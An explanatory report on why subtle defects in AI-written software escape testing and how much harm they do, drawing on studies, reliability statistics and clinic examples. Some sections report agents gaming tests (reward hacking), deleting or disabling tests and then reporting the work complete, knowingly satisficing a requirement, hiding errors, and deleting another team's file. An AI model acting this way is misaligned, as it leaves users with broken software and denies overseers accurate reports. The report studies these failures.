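On 200 of these tasks, every program by Claude Opus 5.5 ran, but 27.5% failed silently. By the strictest standard, an exact match with the reference, 42.5% were wrong somewhere. GPT-5.4-mini failed silently on 71% of all the tasks, including those where its program crashed. Uddin's definition leaves out the crashes, which raises the figure to 75%.

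One error involved a stop, a rule that sells if the price falls a set distance below the purchase price. Some programs instead measured the distance from the current price, which they updated every 15 minutes. With a 2% stop, the price could then fall 1% every 15 minutes all day without triggering a sale. The program would still run normally and draw a believable profit curve.

These strategies are a harsh test because one mistimed sale can change all later decisions. They are also artificial, some of the instructions may be ambiguous, and there is no human score to compare with yet. Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the library of rules, which may have favoured it. The study is good evidence that a model much stronger than Uddin's can still fail silently on a quarter of demanding tasks. Comparing it with Uddin's study cannot show a trend, because the tasks were different.

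Wang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the traders' messages and the code, and asked whether they matched. It accepted all 55 of Claude Opus 5.5's silent failures and all 120 of GPT-5.4-mini's that it judged. It rejected all seven programs that implemented the wrong strategy, but missed mistakes in programs that implemented the right one. If Uddin's judge had the same weakness, the true silent failure rate was above 45%. However, that judge was a newer model that could also see the script's output, and it did find 174 failures. It could also have counted some correct scripts as failures by getting a regulation wrong.

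Newer models do better on some kinds of work. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Luna passed 91% of the 642 tasks in the SWE-bench Pro v2 benchmark, but only 44% of the 113 longer tasks in another benchmark, DeepSWE. In Kryukov and Petrov's web-development tests, Claude Fable 5.1 failed only 8% of its runs. The failure rate depends heavily on how long the task is and how many requirements it has, and the clinic's app is much closer to the web-development tests. All three figures count silent and visible failures together.

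### Misread and loosened requirements

Mehta attributes the repeated wrong patches to the agent misreading the bug report in the same way each time. The patches fit this explanation but do not prove it, because a model can also read a request correctly and then implement it wrongly. Wang and colleagues tested the two steps separately with their cheaper models, which had to pick the rules in the trader's message from a menu before writing the program. Of the 1,767 programs that ran and for which the model had identified every rule and setting correctly, 79% still failed silently. For those models and tasks, implementing the rules was harder than identifying them. Most of the difficulty came from rules that depend on something that happened earlier, such as the purchase price. They did not run this version of the test on Claude Opus 5.5.

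Wang and Zhang document a kind of failure between misreading a requirement and implementing it incorrectly. They looked at the reasoning that agents write out as they work and found cases where an agent considered a correct option but settled for one that broke a requirement. They call this *specification satisficing*, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough.

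In their main example, DeepSeek V4 Flash was extending cattrs, a Python library that turns raw data into structured objects. The task was to let users supply new data for the fields of a record that had failed to convert, "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had converted properly. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which was correct. It then chose to merge in all of the new data instead. This kept an old error message, which the task hadn't asked for, but could overwrite good fields. The agent described this in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The patch passed 67 of the 69 tests, and someone using the library in the ordinary way might never have noticed the defect.

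Agents gave four kinds of reason for such choices:

- The requirement could have another meaning.
- The situation it covers would not arise.
- A weaker version would do.
- It conflicted with another requirement.

The second matters most for rare defects, because code that assumes two patients never press the button at the same time will work in nearly every trial.

Wang and Zhang then tested whether this behaviour causes failures. Asking GPT-5.6-Luna to check its plan for mistakes before writing code barely changed its pass rate, which was 44.2% with the request and 43.4% without it. They then told the agent that it was advising the people who wrote the task, and asked where the description might need to change. After it listed its departures from the description, they told it the description would not change and made it check each departure again. The pass rate rose to 49.6%. Over four runs,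 the average gain was six points, and two other models gained four and six.

This is the best evidence for any of the causes, because the researchers changed how the agent handled these choices and the results improved. But the six-point gain removed only about a tenth of GPT-5.6-Luna's failures, which suggests that the rest either had different causes or involved departures that the agent did not report. The study also used long, detailed task descriptions, while vibe coders often write much less, leaving the agent no written requirement to check its work against.

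### Code that hides its own errors

Programs often fail for reasons outside their control, such as a lost connection or a full disk. Well-written code catches the error and either deals with it or reports it. Code can also catch the error and carry on as if nothing had happened. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a function that saves data and returns the status "ok" if the save works. If the save fails, the function writes a line to a log that few users would open, and still returns "ok".

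AIRA (AI-Induced Risk Audit) is a program that searches code for 15 patterns of this kind. Parris used it to compare 955 files from AI-written pull requests with 955 human-written files, matched for language and size. It found 415 serious cases in the AI files and 231 in the human ones, a ratio of 1.80. Of the patterns Parris reports separately, catching errors too broadly had the largest gap, with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. The AI files had a higher rate of serious cases in all three programming languages tested.

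This shows that the pattern is more common in the AI-written code in that sample. It does not show how often the pattern causes harm, because the tool flags code by its form and some of what it flags is intentional. Parris did not match the files by purpose, and programs that call many outside services need more error handling than others. The size of the difference is also uncertain. An earlier comparison of 300 files per group found a ratio of only 1.32, with no real difference in Python, where the later study found its largest ratio. The human files also had the pattern, with 231 serious cases, so it is not unique to AI.

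Parris suggests that models learn during training to write code that runs but gives wrong results. People rate a model's answers, and a crash looks worse to them than a plausible wrong result, so the model may learn to avoid crashes above all else. Parris calls this the *Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis* and acknowledges that it still needs a direct test, such as comparing the same model before and after this kind of training. The hypothesis is a reasonable guess, but models could also have learned the habit from human code.

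Hidden errors do not explain Uddin's results very well. The scaffold script had no runtime error to hide, because its calculation was valid but left out a rule. Uddin also found that only 16% of scripts had error handling, but more error handling is not always better for the user. A script without any will crash on bad input, which at least alerts the user, while a script that catches the error and prints a default value counts as having error handling. Whether error handling helps the user depends on whether the code reports the errors it catches.

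### Users see the screen and agents change the code

In tests from November 2025, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, vibe-coded more than 15 applications with five tools and sorted the hundreds of failures it found into nine patterns. The last column of the table is inferred from the group's examples.

| Pattern | Example | What the user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A calendar shows its days in one vertical line, not a grid | The fault, immediately |
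| State of the app | Moving a task in a to-do list leaves the tasks in the wrong order | The fault, if they check the order |
| Business rules | A discount meant for whole orders applies to single items | A believable but wrong price |
| Data | The app looks up a ticket with the wrong identifier | A failed update |
| Outside services | The agent used a placeholder for the password-like key that a service requires | A stock sentence in place of a real summary |
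| Security | Ordinary users receive answers based on private administrator files | Nothing unusual |
| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same set-up code | Nothing until somebody changes only one of them |
| Knowledge of the codebase | The agent rewrites a standard algorithm that a library already provides | Nothing, if the rewrite is correct |
| Error handling | A request fails and the app hides the error | A "Generating…" message that never goes away |

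The discount example shows how a wrong rule can pass a test. The shop offers 10% off orders over $40, but the faulty version takes 10% off each item over $40. Both versions take $5 off a single $50 item, so a shop owner who tests the app with that item sees the correct discount. A customer who buys two $30 items should get $6 off but gets no discount.

DAPLab attributes many of these failures to a mismatch between what users see on the screen and what agents see in the code. A user who reports that an error message keeps appearing wants the underlying problem fixed, but the agent can satisfy the literal request by removing the message. In the clinic, the manager pasted an error message back to the AI, and a minute later the appointments page seemed to work. The AI may have repaired the fault, or it may have made the page show an empty list whenever the fault occurs. On a day with no appointments,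 she could not tell the difference.

The examples are real, but the explanation is DAPLab's interpretation of them. DAPLab did not compare users who could see what the code did with users who could not, and its summary does not count how often each pattern occurred. The summary also contrasts visible bugs in traditional software with silent ones in vibe-coded software. Parris's human-written files show that this contrast is too sharp, and several of the nine patterns are immediately visible.

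### Cheating on the check

An agent can also make a test pass without solving the problem, for instance by writing code that returns the expected answers for the test's inputs. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) has a separate category for agents that mask an error or a failing test and leave the bug in place.

AI agents sometimes game the tests meant to check their work. In experiments with six frontier models, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of them cheated, and 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, found cheating in 0.8% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% with Gemini 4 Neon across 25 scenarios. The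 Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) gives the tracker's figures for Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The tracker also counts agents that overstep their limits, so only part of these rates reflects gaming tests. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one agent that deleted a file another team was using.

Tests designed to tempt agents into misrepresenting their success overstate how often they do so in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of such misrepresentation in around 2% of them. In one, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format deleted a test it could not convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they should not disable a test and then disabled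 it anyway, so not all of these cases were accidents.

Severe misreporting occurs in around 2% of sessions, much less often than the wrong results that Uddin, Mehta and Wang and colleagues measured, so it probably accounts for only a small part of them. The agents in those studies mostly had no visible tests to cheat on, but vibe coders who ask their agent to write tests and then make them pass do give it that opportunity.

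## Why do subtle defects survive testing?

Rare defects survive testing because testers seldom use the software enough to trigger them. Silent defects survive because a tester who sees a wrong result often has no correct result to compare it with. An AI can write automated tests for both, but in experiments these tests often miss the defects in AI-written code, partly because they repeat the code's mistakes.

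### How many uses does it take?

If somebody notices every failure, a defect that causes a failure in a fraction *p* of uses will stay hidden through *n* independent uses with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a defect, there is about a 98% chance that twenty trial uses won't trigger it (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98). Ten thousand real uses would trigger it about ten times on average, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 22,000. A vibe coder who tries an app twenty times before putting it online therefore leaves nearly all of the testing to users.

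The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean trial. Set the probability of a clean trial to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* uses produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the rate were any higher, *n* uses without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact version for small clinical trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect.

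After twenty bookings without a failure, the failure rate of the clinic's app could still be as high as 14%, or one booking in seven, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 bookings without a failure, which the clinic would reach in 15 working weeks at 40 bookings a day. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) also gives 3,000 uses for safety software, and 4,600 for 99% confidence.

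All 3,000 uses should be of the same version, because any change can introduce a new fault. If the manager asked the AI for a change every week, no version would handle more than 200 bookings, and the bound would never get below 1.5%. Bookings made on earlier versions would still be some evidence, since a change such as a new colour scheme probably does not affect the booking code. But she does not read the code, so she cannot tell which changes affected it.

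### What a quick trial leaves behind

A short trial also changes the mixture of defects. Take a program with ten defects that each fail in half of all uses and ten that each fail in one use in 1,000. Somebody uses it twenty times, and the AI correctly repairs every defect that shows itself:

| | Ten defects with *p* = 0.5 | Ten defects with *p* = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given defect escapes | About 1 in a million | 98% |
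| Expected number found | 10 | 0.2 |
| Expected number left | 0 | 9.8 |

Before the trial, almost every use hit at least one defect, and afterwards only about one in 100 does. But ten defects remain, nearly half of the total, and all of them are rare. Finding them all would take about 2,900 more uses on average, including 1,000 for the last one alone.

Real programs follow the same pattern. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reproduces data from an experiment in which testers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.26% with three removed. Removing another three reduced the rate only to 0.077%.

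In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured how often AI-written programs fail after passing a short test. They had coding agents write 69 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, each using a different combination of agent, model and programming language. Of these, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests. On a million further random inputs, those 48 failed an average of 387 times each, or about once in 2,600 inputs. A program with that failure rate would pass 200 tests about 93% of the time.

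The defects that do most damage after a trial are not necessarily the rarest. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, work this out for a defect that causes failures at a rate λ:

1. The defect survives *t* uses undiscovered with probability e^(−λ*t*).
2. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after those uses is therefore λe^(−λ*t*).
3. That contribution is largest when λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e*t*).

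After twenty uses, the worst remaining defects are those that appear about once in twenty uses, because testers have usually found the more common ones and the rarer ones seldom cause failures. With *N* defects, the program's expected failure rate after *t* uses is at most *N*/(e*t*), however often each defect appears. A program with twenty defects would need about 7,400 uses to bring this limit below 1/1,000. Bishop and Bloomfield expect real programs to do better than this worst case, usually by less than a factor of ten.

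The number of bugs already fixed is a poor guide to the number that remain. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a large commercial system in which almost all the faults found before release were in modules that then had almost no faults in use. They suggest thorough testing of those modules as the explanation, though they had no data on testing effort to confirm it. A vibe coder who has fixed thirty bugs may have few left to find, or many.

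### Trials that are too much alike

The formula assumes that the uses are independent and that each is equally likely to trigger the defect. The manager's January trial breaks both assumptions. Her twenty ordinary bookings are so alike that they are closer to one trial than to twenty. The late-reminder defect has *p* = 0 for every booking she makes in January, and *p* = 1 for a booking made just before the clocks change for an appointment just after. For the double-booking defect, *p* is zero while she tests alone and highest when many patients are on the page at once, for example just after the clinic opens a new week of slots.

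Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in future use must be identical to the mix in the record of past use, not just very similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode, which stops it doing its normal job. The supplier's records don't contain that combination, so the software looks reliable. If the combination occasionally occurs at a new customer's site, the software will fail there each time.

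Conditions that stay the same throughout testing can also hide a dependency. In another of their cases, a developer assured safety assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. More tests with GPS available would not have exposed the problem.

Later uses can also depend on data left over from earlier ones. An app might work well until the diary holds more appointments than fit on one screen, and a trial that starts with an empty diary will not reach that point. Similarly, the clinic's record of successful bookings is no evidence that a new kind of use, such as online cancellation, will work.

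A tester can also break the assumptions on purpose. Pressing the button on two phones at the same moment, or booking across a clock change, raises *p* from near zero to a much higher value. But the tester has to suspect the problem first, and someone who has never heard of a race condition is unlikely to try pressing the button on two phones at once.

### How far testing can go

Many faults cause failures so rarely that no realistic trial would find them. Edward Adams published the classic data in 1984, after analysing the design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. About a third of these faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation (Ladkin, 2005, *Taking Software Seriously*). Customers could still find them because many customers ran the same software. If 5,000 installations run a program for a year, a fault that rare causes about one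 failure.

Ladkin concludes that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. That probably overstates the problem, because a fault that shows up once in 5,000 years causes very few failures. Fenton and Neil instead conclude from the same data that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures. A 5,000-year fault hardly matters to a single clinic, which is more affected by faults that are too rare to show up in an afternoon's trial but common enough to show up in a year of bookings.

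Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot prove very high reliability. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical target for life-critical systems. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce a single failure.

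Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They asked what somebody with no prior opinion of a program should expect after watching it run without failure for a time *t*₀. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The chance of another failure-free period as long as the one already observed is therefore exactly one half. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, someone must first observe a billion hours without failure. In the clinic example, twenty clean trial bookings give only about a one-in-three chance that a first day of 40 bookings will also be clean. That estimate is too pessimistic for an ordinary web page, because experience with similar software is a reason to expect better. Littlewood and Strigini argue that for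 ultra-reliable systems, past experience is rarely strong enough to make up for the limited testing.

They also show how slowly testing improves reliability. In data from a military-style command and control system, testers had run the software for 6,380 units of time by the 40th failure, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, they had run it for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. The estimate had grown less than fourfold after nearly twelve times as much testing.

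Testing can still work for a booking app. A target of one failure in 1,000 uses takes a millionth as many uses to check as one in a billion, and ordinary use supplies that many in months. But the calculation works only if somebody notices each failure.

### A wrong answer that looks right

Ladkin and Littlewood list perfect detection of failures as a condition for using these statistics, and Bishop and Bloomfield assume it too. Silent defects violate this condition by definition. If people notice only a share *v* of the failures, then *n* uses with no noticed failure show only that the true failure rate is below 3/(*nv*), rather than 3/*n*. If they notice one failure in ten, 3,000 apparently clean uses show only that the rate is below 1/100. If they notice none, no number of apparently clean uses puts a bound on the rate.

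Testing for silent defects therefore needs a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether each answer is correct. Butler and Finelli point out that checking each answer often makes a test slower than the program itself. The clinic manager could expose the defect in an hour by counting the month's kept appointments by hand and comparing the total with the app's summary. She is unlikely to do this every month, because she asked for the app partly to avoid counting.

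An automatic test compares the software's output with an expected result, but whoever writes the test must supply that result, and in vibe coding that is usually the AI. Suppose the manager asks it to test the reminders. It might write a test that makes a booking on a Friday in March for 10:00 the following Tuesday and checks that the app stores a reminder time of 8:00 UTC. The clocks go forward that weekend, so the correct time is 7:00 UTC. The app stores 8:00 and the test passes, because the AI made the same mistake in the code and in the test.

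### Tests that repeat the mistake

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write Python solutions to tasks from three standard collections, ten attempts per task. From the solutions that ran but gave a wrong answer, they discarded those that failed more than half of the official tests, then chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. The models' tests caught about 14% of these faults when written after the faulty code and 25% when written before any code, from the task description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

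The faulty code misled the models, but it explains only part of the problem, since even tests written without it missed three-quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately picked faults that are hard to expose, which lowers the detection rates both with and without the faulty code. A model that misunderstands a task may also do so whether or not it has seen any code. The models were mostly small ones, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

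Some tests pass only when the bug is present. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) calls a test *misguided* if it passes on the buggy program and fails on the corrected one. Models given the buggy program wrote many more misguided tests than models given the corrected one. On average, only 3% of the tests written by models given the buggy program exposed the bug. The share of bugs caught could be higher, because one such test is enough to catch a bug. But misguided tests can also undo a later fix. If someone corrects the reminder times, the test that expects 8:00 will fail, and an agent instructed to make all the tests pass may put the bug back.

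*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) evaluated AI-written tests on faults in programs by five models. Providing inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour helped only a little, and the tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults. Since the tests already had the right inputs, the remaining difficulty was probably in stating the right result.

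Comparing the program with a second version written by a different AI gives a more independent oracle, but not a fully independent one. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, two or more of the 48 programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. They traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A 1986 experiment with 27 programs written by people also found shared failures, so the problem is not unique to AI. Mehta's agents, which submitted much the same wrong patch five times in a row, are a more extreme case. Comparison still has some value, because letting three of the 48 programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

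### Can a model find a bug in plausible code?

Vibe coders often ask the AI to check its own work, so it matters how well models can find a bug that nobody has pointed out. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 173 faulty programs that AI models wrote for 76 programming-competition problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The dataset leaves out programs that crashed and pairs each faulty program with a correct one written by a human.

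Twelve models received a problem and a faulty program and had to write a test, which consisted of an input and its correct output. A test succeeded if the faulty program failed it and the correct program passed. In one version of the task, the model was told that the program had a bug. In the other, it first had to determine whether there was one, which is closer to a vibe coder asking "is this right?"

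| Model | Solves the problem itself | Exposes the bug when told there is one | Exposes the bug when it must judge for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 70.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 26.0% | 15.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 63.1% | 61.3% | 49.9% |

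Skill at writing code did not guarantee skill at finding bugs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the problems than any other model, but exposed fewer than half of the bugs when it had to judge for itself whether a program was faulty. In most of its failures, it correctly decided that the program was faulty but did not produce a test that proved it.

In VIBEPASS, the models mainly struggled to find an input that triggered the bug. On average 86% of their inputs were valid, but only 64% triggered it. Once a model had such an input, it nearly always gave the correct output. This seems to contradict the 30% ceiling in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, where the models had triggering inputs and still failed. The tasks may explain the difference, since competition problems define the correct output for every input exactly, while a vibe coder's request for "a reminder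 two hours before" does not. Working out the correct output is therefore probably a bigger obstacle in vibe coding than in VIBEPASS.

Bansal and colleagues also asked the models to repair the programs. Without a test, the models succeeded 47.6% of the time. When they wrote their own test first, the rate fell to 41.6%, apparently because wrong tests led them to wrong repairs. When the tests were good, repairs succeeded about as often as without a test (64.2% against 63.9%).

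The models in VIBEPASS are now several releases old, and their successors probably find more of these bugs. The bugs were also easier to trigger than many in real software, since each one made its program fail at least a tenth of the official tests. The scores cover only faulty programs, so they do not measure how often a model would report a bug in correct code. False alarms are a real risk, since the agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested often "fixed" programs that already worked.

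### What the tests in vibe-coded projects are worth

Missing tests are becoming a less common reason for defects to survive. About half of the vibe-coded projects that Hora and colleagues examined had test files, but the share rose from 18.2% of projects started in the first two months after Karpathy coined "vibe coding" to 72.2% of those started in late 2026.

Vibe-coded projects that have tests usually have few. The median is 13 test files, about the same as in similar projects (15) and far fewer than in popular ones (more than 230). Whether a project has tests also depends on the kind of software. Only 40% of the projects written mainly in JavaScript or TypeScript, the usual languages for web applications, had tests, compared with 69% of those in Rust. A project may also have tests but not run them. About 30% of all vibe-coded projects had an automated set-up that mentions tests and could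 run them after each change, compared with 41% of similar projects.

Nearly half of the vibe-coded projects with tests had them in the first saved version. In those projects, the AI probably wrote the code and the tests in one session, the arrangement Konstantinou and colleagues warn about, although the files do not show which came first. About a quarter of saved changes modify the tests, perhaps because somebody maintains them carefully or because an agent rewrites them whenever they fail.

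Counting test files does not measure their quality. A common measure of quality is *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run. According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), AI-written tests with higher coverage tend to find more bugs, but those tests were generated from correct code. A vibe coder's tests are usually generated from code that may be wrong. The reminder test that expects 8:00 UTC runs every line of the reminder code, so it counts towards full coverage.

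## Are subtle defects more dangerous than obvious ones?

Silent defects tend to do more damage than visible ones of the same severity because the damage continues until somebody notices. Rarity alone doesn't increase the damage. A rare defect that everybody notices does its damage later than a common one, but doesn't do more. Many subtle defects do little damage, and some of the worst reported failures involving AI coding tools were obvious.

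### Harm before discovery

Suppose that each failure does an amount of harm *h*, that somebody notices it with probability *v*, and that the owner fixes the defect as soon as somebody does. The average number of failures, counting the one that gives the defect away, is

1 × *v* + 2 × *v*(1 − *v*) + 3 × *v*(1 − *v*)² + … = 1/*v*

so the expected harm before discovery is *h*/*v*. With *h* = 50 euros, a defect that somebody notices at once costs 50 euros. A defect that people notice one time in twenty costs 1,000 euros on average.

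The result does not depend on *p*, the share of uses that trigger the defect. *p* affects only how long discovery takes, which is 1/(*pv*) uses on average. If the 1,000-euro defect causes a failure once in 1,000 uses, discovery takes 20,000 uses, or about two years at the clinic's 40 bookings a day.

Obvious defects also have the advantage of appearing early, when *h* is small. The clinic manager's crash cost her a minute, because she was the only user that afternoon. The app's other defects waited for real patients. With invented but plausible costs, the model gives:

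| Defect | Cost of each failure (*h*) | Chance that somebody notices (*v*) | Expected cost (*h*/*v*) | Average time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients get the same slot | €40 | 1 | €40 | Ten working weeks |
| The reminder goes out an hour late | €2 | 1 in 100 | €200 | Over three years, at 30 late reminders each spring |
| The monthly total includes cancelled appointments | €600 | 1 in 24 | €14,400 | Two years |

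The last row assumes that the manager uses the total to pay a visiting doctor 30 euros per kept appointment, and that 20 patients cancel each month. If she only looks at the total, the defect costs nothing.

### Tracing and repairing the records

In the model, the harm stops when somebody notices the defect. In practice, somebody must then find and correct every wrong record, which can take longer than fixing the code. If each record costs *r* to repair, the expected cost rises to (*h* + *r*)/*v*, so defects that are harder to notice also have higher expected repair costs.

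A much larger, real case than the clinic's occurred in a hospital system, though nobody has suggested that AI wrote the software. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) describes a records system that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced at a medical centre in October 2020. When ordering an X-ray or a follow-up appointment, staff chose a location from a list. If they picked one that did not match the order, the system accepted the order as successful but filed it in a queue that staff could not see. By June 2021, more than 11,000 orders had gone undelivered.

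Clinical reviewers found that 149 of 1,286 events had harmed patients, 95 slightly, 52 moderately and two seriously. In one of the serious cases, a patient at risk of suicide never got his follow-up appointment and later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand. The VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report and attributed most unfulfilled orders to human error. But the old system alerted clinicians to invalid orders and prevented anyone from signing them. The difference in harm came largely from the new system hiding the same kind of mistake.

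Finding the defect quickly did not end the problem. A radiology technician reported a lost order four days after the launch, after patients had asked about missing appointments, and the supplier found over 2,000 more the next day. Staff had to cancel and re-enter each one by hand. The supplier did not add a warning until February 2022. That June, an official told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but it held 522 when they checked it on the morning of the meeting.

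The VA's safety team scored such problems on severity, frequency and how easily staff could detect them, which correspond to *h*, *p* and *v*. It rated the hidden queue as major, frequent and very difficult to detect.

### When other systems rely on the output

A wrong result can do more harm in the next system than in the one that produced it. In autumn 2020, an Excel spreadsheet in England's Covid-19 reporting system reached its maximum number of rows and dropped any further cases. According to *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, this kept 15,841 cases from reaching contact tracers on time between 25 September and 2 October, about 15 to 20% of all cases in the country. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* notes that the patients got their test results as usual, so they had no reason to complain. The harm fell on their contacts, who did not know that anyone should have called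 them.

Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber studied the error by comparing areas that, by chance, it had affected to different degrees. Infections and deaths later rose more in the areas with more delayed cases. City A.M.'s *Excel glitch "propelled England to a different stage of the pandemic"* reports their estimate of 1,500 excess deaths, and that Public Health England called the estimates "misleading". Even if the true figure was far lower, a user could not have judged the harm from what the spreadsheet showed. The defect also had no effect until the file grew large enough, so a trial with a few hundred rows would not have revealed it.

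### Users who stop checking

The model also treats *v* as constant, but people check less when a system has been right for a while, which psychologists call *automation complacency*. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) traces the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the practice they need to step in.

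Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks visibly, and in two it passed them but contained a silent defect. One silent defect was a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

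Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. In 65 tasks they did more than run the supplied checks, but often they only reran the example or asked the agent to check its own work. Their tests produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, and in five of those they failed to recognise the evidence. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, which suggests that a vibe coder who cannot program would do badly.

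A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over all the tasks, having already seen a visible failure made no difference (40% against 39%). The participants knew that nothing depended on their code, so they may have checked less than they would at work.

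If *v* falls over time, some defects may never be noticed. Suppose that people have a one in five chance of noticing the first failure, and that each failure they miss makes them a tenth less likely to notice the next. If *v* stayed at one in five, they would be certain to notice eventually, after five failures on average. With the falling *v*, there is about a 12% chance that nobody ever notices, in which case the harm continues for as long as people use the software. Rarity can also increase the harm, because a defect that fails once in 1,000 uses gives people hundreds of good results between failures, and they may stop checking.

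### When nobody understands the code

The person who notices a failure in vibe-coded software may be unable to repair it. Brent Roose (2026), in *Artifical Debt*, describes a call from his cousin, who had vibe-coded a web application for a local basketball club a year earlier. It had stopped working two days before an important game, and the club apparently could not play without it. The cousin did not know how to fix it, and prompting the AI had not helped. Roose, a programmer, declined to debug unfamiliar code in that time and advised him to try another agent.

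This was a visible failure, so it is no evidence that silent ones are worse, but it does show that noticing a failure may not be enough to end it. Professionals don't always understand AI-generated code either. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh. It found that 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them that they could not explain afterwards, and 99.1% had accepted AI code that later proved to contain a subtle bug. The second figure includes anyone to whom this had happened even once, so it is less alarming than it looks. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' own accounts, likewise found that vibe coders were confused when they tried to understand the code.

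Poor understanding of the code makes both kinds of defect harder to fix, but probably silent ones more so. The manager saw the crash while the AI was still working on the page. If she discovers the wrong totals two years later, she will have to explain the problem to an AI that has changed the app many times since and has no memory of that session.

### Why many subtle defects do little harm

Most faults in mature software seldom cause failures, and a few of them cause most of the trouble, as Fenton and Neil concluded from IBM's data. The simple model overlooks this because it lets the software run until somebody notices. Over a limited number of uses *n*, the expected harm is

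(*h*/*v*) × (1 − (1 − *pv*)ⁿ)

For the defect that fails once in 1,000 uses and costs 50 euros per failure, the first 1,000 uses cost about 49 euros if people notice one failure in twenty, and 32 euros if they notice every one. After 20,000 uses, the total costs are 632 and 50 euros. Unnoticed failures make a large difference only when people use the software long enough for them to accumulate, and many vibe-coded apps will not last that long.

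Harmful failures also tend to attract attention. Nobody noticed the late reminders partly because they did so little harm, and many other defects go unnoticed for the same reason. The exceptions are failures that hurt someone who cannot connect the harm to the software, or that benefit the person best placed to notice them. If the clinic's total were too low, the underpaid doctor would complain in the first month, but he may not check a payment that is too high.

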